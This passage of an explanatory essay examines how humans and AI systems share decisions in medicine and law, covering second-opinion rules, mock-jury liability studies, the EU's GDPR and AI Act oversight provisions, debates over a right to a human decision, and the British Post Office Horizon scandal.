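Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, reject the first step. Two physicians may reach the same diagnosis for different reasons, or by coincidence, and they can tell whether they really agree only by comparing their reasons. A physician can't do this with an opaque AI, even when it gives the same diagnosis. So if the AI's opacity makes a second physician necessary when it disagrees with the first, it should also make one necessary when it agrees. Every case would then need another physician, and using AI would take more time than it saved. Jongsma and Sand regard this as a possible reason to drop the rule.

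Agreement can mislead, but that doesn't mean agreement and disagreement need the same response. In the earlier example, an 80% accurate human and an independent, 90% accurate machine agree on 740 of 1,000 cases and are wrong on 20 of those. If a second physician, also independent and 80% accurate, reviewed all 740, she would object to 16 of the wrong answers and 144 of the right ones. Nine in ten of her objections would be mistaken, and someone would have to settle 160 new disputes. In the 260 cases where the human and machine disagree, one of them must be wrong, so a review is much more useful.

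A hospital can instead use the random checks of agreed cases described earlier to justify its reliance on agreement once, for the whole system. Jongsma and Sand prefer a similar remedy. They want physicians to take on duties before anything goes wrong, such as monitoring whether a system's accuracy declines and whether its data are good enough.

In a later paper with Jan-Christoph Heilinger, Kempt and Nagel ask less of the physician. They let her break the tie herself, which they call her "prerogative to be wrong", but she must have reasons for rejecting a reasonable diagnosis from the AI. Accepting the blame if she is wrong is not enough. The patient gets an explanation without waiting for a second opinion, but the physician judges whether her own reasons are adequate.

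The paper also suggests that a physician deserves less blame for a wrong diagnosis if the AI agreed with it. That seems fair when the physician made her own judgment first. But if hospitals reduced blame whenever the physician and the AI had agreed, physicians would have a reason to agree with the AI whether or not it was right.

In their 2026 paper, Pozzi and colleagues return to the problem of agreement and adopt the term "false confirmation" for cases in which the physician and the AI are both wrong and the AI's answer makes the physician more confident. They also point out that a second physician can exchange reasons with the first, but this does not resolve the disagreement with the AI. Both physicians may still be unable to say why it reached a different answer. The rule therefore gives the patient someone who can defend the final diagnosis, but not a full explanation of the dispute.

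### How liability works

A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused an injury. A wrong diagnosis is not automatically a breach, because the court asks what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in the same circumstances. In the United States, a lay jury usually decides this after hearing experts hired by each side. German judges rely heavily on court-appointed experts.

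Traditionally, injury claims mainly target the clinician. The review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* explains that AI complicates this, because the developer, the manufacturer and the hospital may each have contributed to the error. It is also harder to prove who caused the injury if nobody can tell why the system gave a wrong answer.

Some legal scholars expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from following AI. Courts have tended to favour standard care, so a doctor who followed an AI's unusual recommendation would take a legal risk. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this on US adults in March 2020 (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI about her chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard dose or one five times as large, and the doctor either followed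 the advice or gave the other dose. In every version, the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German adults and physicians. The table groups average ratings by the dose the patient received, which isolates the effect of the AI's opinion.

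| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

In every group, doctors got lower ratings when the AI had disagreed with them, even if they gave the standard dose. Among US adults, the difference was 1.2 points in 2020 and 0.4 points in 2023. The two samples came from different survey panels, so the smaller difference in 2023 does not show that people have become less impressed by AI. In the German samples, some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

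The results give little support to the fear that the law punishes doctors for following unusual advice from an AI. When the AI recommended the larger dose, participants gave similar ratings to following the advice and refusing it. But they judged only one invented case, heard no expert witnesses and did not deliberate with other jurors. Most malpractice claims also end in a settlement, although the likely verdict affects how much a hospital offers.

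### Whether verdicts push doctors to defer

An experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues comes closer to the disputes over scans described earlier. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI wasn't mentioned, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

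The radiologist made the same mistake each time, but it looked less excusable when the AI had raised an alarm. When the AI had not raised one, that protected her only slightly. A radiologist who wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a strong reason to act on the AI's alarms but little reason to adopt its all-clears. If she acts accordingly, she will order more tests whenever either she or the AI suspects something. The hospital would then be using the "either" rule without having compared the harm of a miss with the harm of a false alarm.

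Such lawsuits also give jurors an unrepresentative view of overrides. The London arbitrators were nearly always right when they overruled the AI's alarms, but only the 93 cancers they dismissed could lead to such a lawsuit. A jury that hears about one of them learns that the AI was right and the doctor overruled it, but not how many needless tests the same doctor prevented.

Telling jurors how often the AI errs can help a radiologist's defense. When the AI had missed the bleed too, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from half to a third once they knew how often its all-clears were wrong. In a 2026 follow-up, described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75% of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a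 second reading would also protect a radiologist when the AI misses the abnormality.

None of these experiments measured whether doctors change their decisions because they fear a verdict. Tacconelli and colleagues think malpractice law may affect doctors indirectly, through insurers and hospital policies. The bail research described earlier suggests that protection from blame can change decisions, so some pressure to defer to the machine is likely. That pressure would do harm mainly when the doctor has information the machine lacks, or suspects a rare disease that the machine seldom proposes.

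The override records recommended earlier could reduce the pressure, because a doctor's lawyer could use them to show a jury how often such overrides are right.

### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with that person, if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, face stricter conditions.

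An organisation cannot always avoid the GDPR's Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. A bank whose staff almost never depart from a score can therefore fall under Article 22 even though a person signs every letter.

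In February 2025 the same court strengthened the right to an explanation. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had applied to her data, and that a mathematical formula would not be enough.

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can automate most significant decisions that don't use sensitive data, as long as they inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

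Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

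These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used for listed purposes such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, the date is 2 August 2028.

Article 14 also contains a rare legal requirement for a second human. If a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, for example by matching faces in a crowd to a watchlist, the organisation may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, migration, border and asylum uses are exempt where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, so it may be missing where a mistaken match does the most harm.

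Suppose a system produces 9 correct matches and 100 false ones, and each checker confirms 95% of the correct matches and 10% of the false ones. With one checker, about 9 correct and 10 false matches remain. If two independent checkers must both confirm a match, about 8 correct matches and 1 false one remain. But if the second checker repeats the first one's answer half the time, 5 or 6 false matches remain. Most of the benefit of a second checker therefore depends on the two working separately.

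None of these rules requires the human to be right more often than the machine. Article 22 gives people a way to contest some decisions, and Article 14 gives overseers the means to intervene. A hospital could comply with both even if its doctors did no better than chance at settling disagreements with the machine.

### When the human hides the fault

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that lawmakers often add a person to a system without asking what that person is supposed to do. They call this mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers notice a weakness in an algorithm and add a human to make up for it, expecting the pair to have the strengths of both. But combining them creates new problems. For example, the person may stop paying attention because the machine is usually right.

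The paper distinguishes several jobs a human might have, including correcting errors, keeping things running when the machine fails, justifying decisions, protecting people's dignity, accepting responsibility and slowing the process down. These jobs can conflict. For example, a reviewer who has to correct errors in thousands of cases has very little time for each, which makes it hard to slow down hasty decisions as well.

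A person whose real job is to accept responsibility can make a faulty system look safer than it is. When something goes wrong, the organisation can blame whoever approved the output and leave the software unchanged. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because the human absorbs the blame as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Even good reviewers can hide a fault, as when Allegheny County's child-welfare workers corrected wrong risk scores without repairing the tool.

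Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the human and the machine as one system, citing railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as examples. They used the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid. The final Act improves on simply requiring a human, because it specifies what overseers must be able to do and requires organisations to train and support them. But it would address the criticism more fully if it also required organisations to measure how well the human and the machine decide together.

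### Whether people have a right to a human decision

A person might want a human to decide even if the machine is more accurate. In *Hardwiring Hercules?*, Cox (2026) finds the main argument on each side of this debate weaker than it looks.

Supporters of a right to a human decision often argue that a human can explain it. In important decisions such as court rulings, they want the stated reasons to match the ones that produced the result. Cox replies that even conscientious judges often fail to give such reasons, because they are sometimes unsure what they ought to do, which she calls "normative uncertainty". For example, a judge may think a harsh sentence is 60% likely to be the just one. If wrongly imposing it would be five times as bad as wrongly imposing a light one, the judge should choose the light sentence. In the written ruling, the judge will probably argue that the light sentence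 is just and not mention the uncertainty behind the choice.

Opponents argue that people are entitled only to the better decision, whoever makes it. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, for instance, has proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one. Cox objects that this assumes we know what "better" means. Designers usually have to give a machine a fixed objective, and if they pick one while unsure what is right, they ignore how bad the wrong choice would be.

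This second objection is strongest for disputes about values, such as how much risk of bleeding a patient should accept to treat a small clot. It has little force when the question is whether a mammogram shows cancer, because everyone wants the correct answer and later tests can reveal it. Designers can also leave a machine uncertain about its objective, as in the off-switch game, though they still have to decide which objectives it should consider. The case for a right to a human decision is therefore stronger on questions of value than on questions of fact, where a right to contest the decision probably protects people more.

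### Horizon

The prosecutions of British subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run local post offices, show how badly things can go when that right fails. From 1999 the Post Office used Horizon, an accounting system built by a company that became part of Fujitsu. It was ordinary software rather than AI. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the subpostmaster usually had to make up the difference. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases involving Horizon data. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions.

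When the software showed a shortfall and a subpostmaster insisted that no money was missing, the software's figure nearly always stood. From 2005 the software had no option for recording a shortfall as disputed. The subpostmaster could ring a helpline, but had to accept the figure to keep trading.

English law also made the figures hard to contest in court. Until 2000, a prosecutor who relied on computer records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed this requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. A defendant could challenge this presumption, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that contained the evidence of faults.

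Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, repeatedly asked for more Horizon data before her trial in 2010. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. The verdict depended on the presumption that the computer was reliable, yet a Post Office lawyer then expressed hope that her conviction would discourage other defendants from attacking Horizon.

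The presumption wrongly equates a computer's overall reliability with its reliability in disputed cases. Suppose 12,000 branches produce 144,000 monthly accounts a year, and the software wrongly reports a serious shortfall in one account out of 10,000. That makes about 14 false shortfalls a year. If thefts cause another 14, half of the people under suspicion are innocent, even though the software is right 99.99% of the time.

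Investigators, lawyers, judges and jurors all considered these cases, but most of them relied on the same figures and could not examine the software. They therefore repeated the errors in those figures, and their agreement made the accounts look more trustworthy than they were.

A group of subpostmasters led by Alan Bates sued the Post Office, and in December 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, partly because the Post Office had failed to disclose what it knew about the system. In May 2024 Parliament passed a law quashing most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, so people did not have to appeal one by one. The government had paid more than £1 billion in compensation by mid-2025, so taxpayers bore much of the cost of the Post Office's mistakes.

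The 2024 law left the presumption in place. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on whether to change it. Courts can't hear from a software expert about every text message or breath test, so one difficulty is deciding which computer evidence needs more scrutiny. In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, had suggested to the ministry that anyone relying on computer records should first disclose the system's known errors and how its owner manages them. Such disclosure would cost little for a well-run system and would have given Misra much of what she asked for.

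The EU is moving towards the opposite presumption in claims for compensation. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. A court must presume that a product was defective if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, or if technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that one is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so it would not help a subpostmaster recover money paid to cover a false shortfall.
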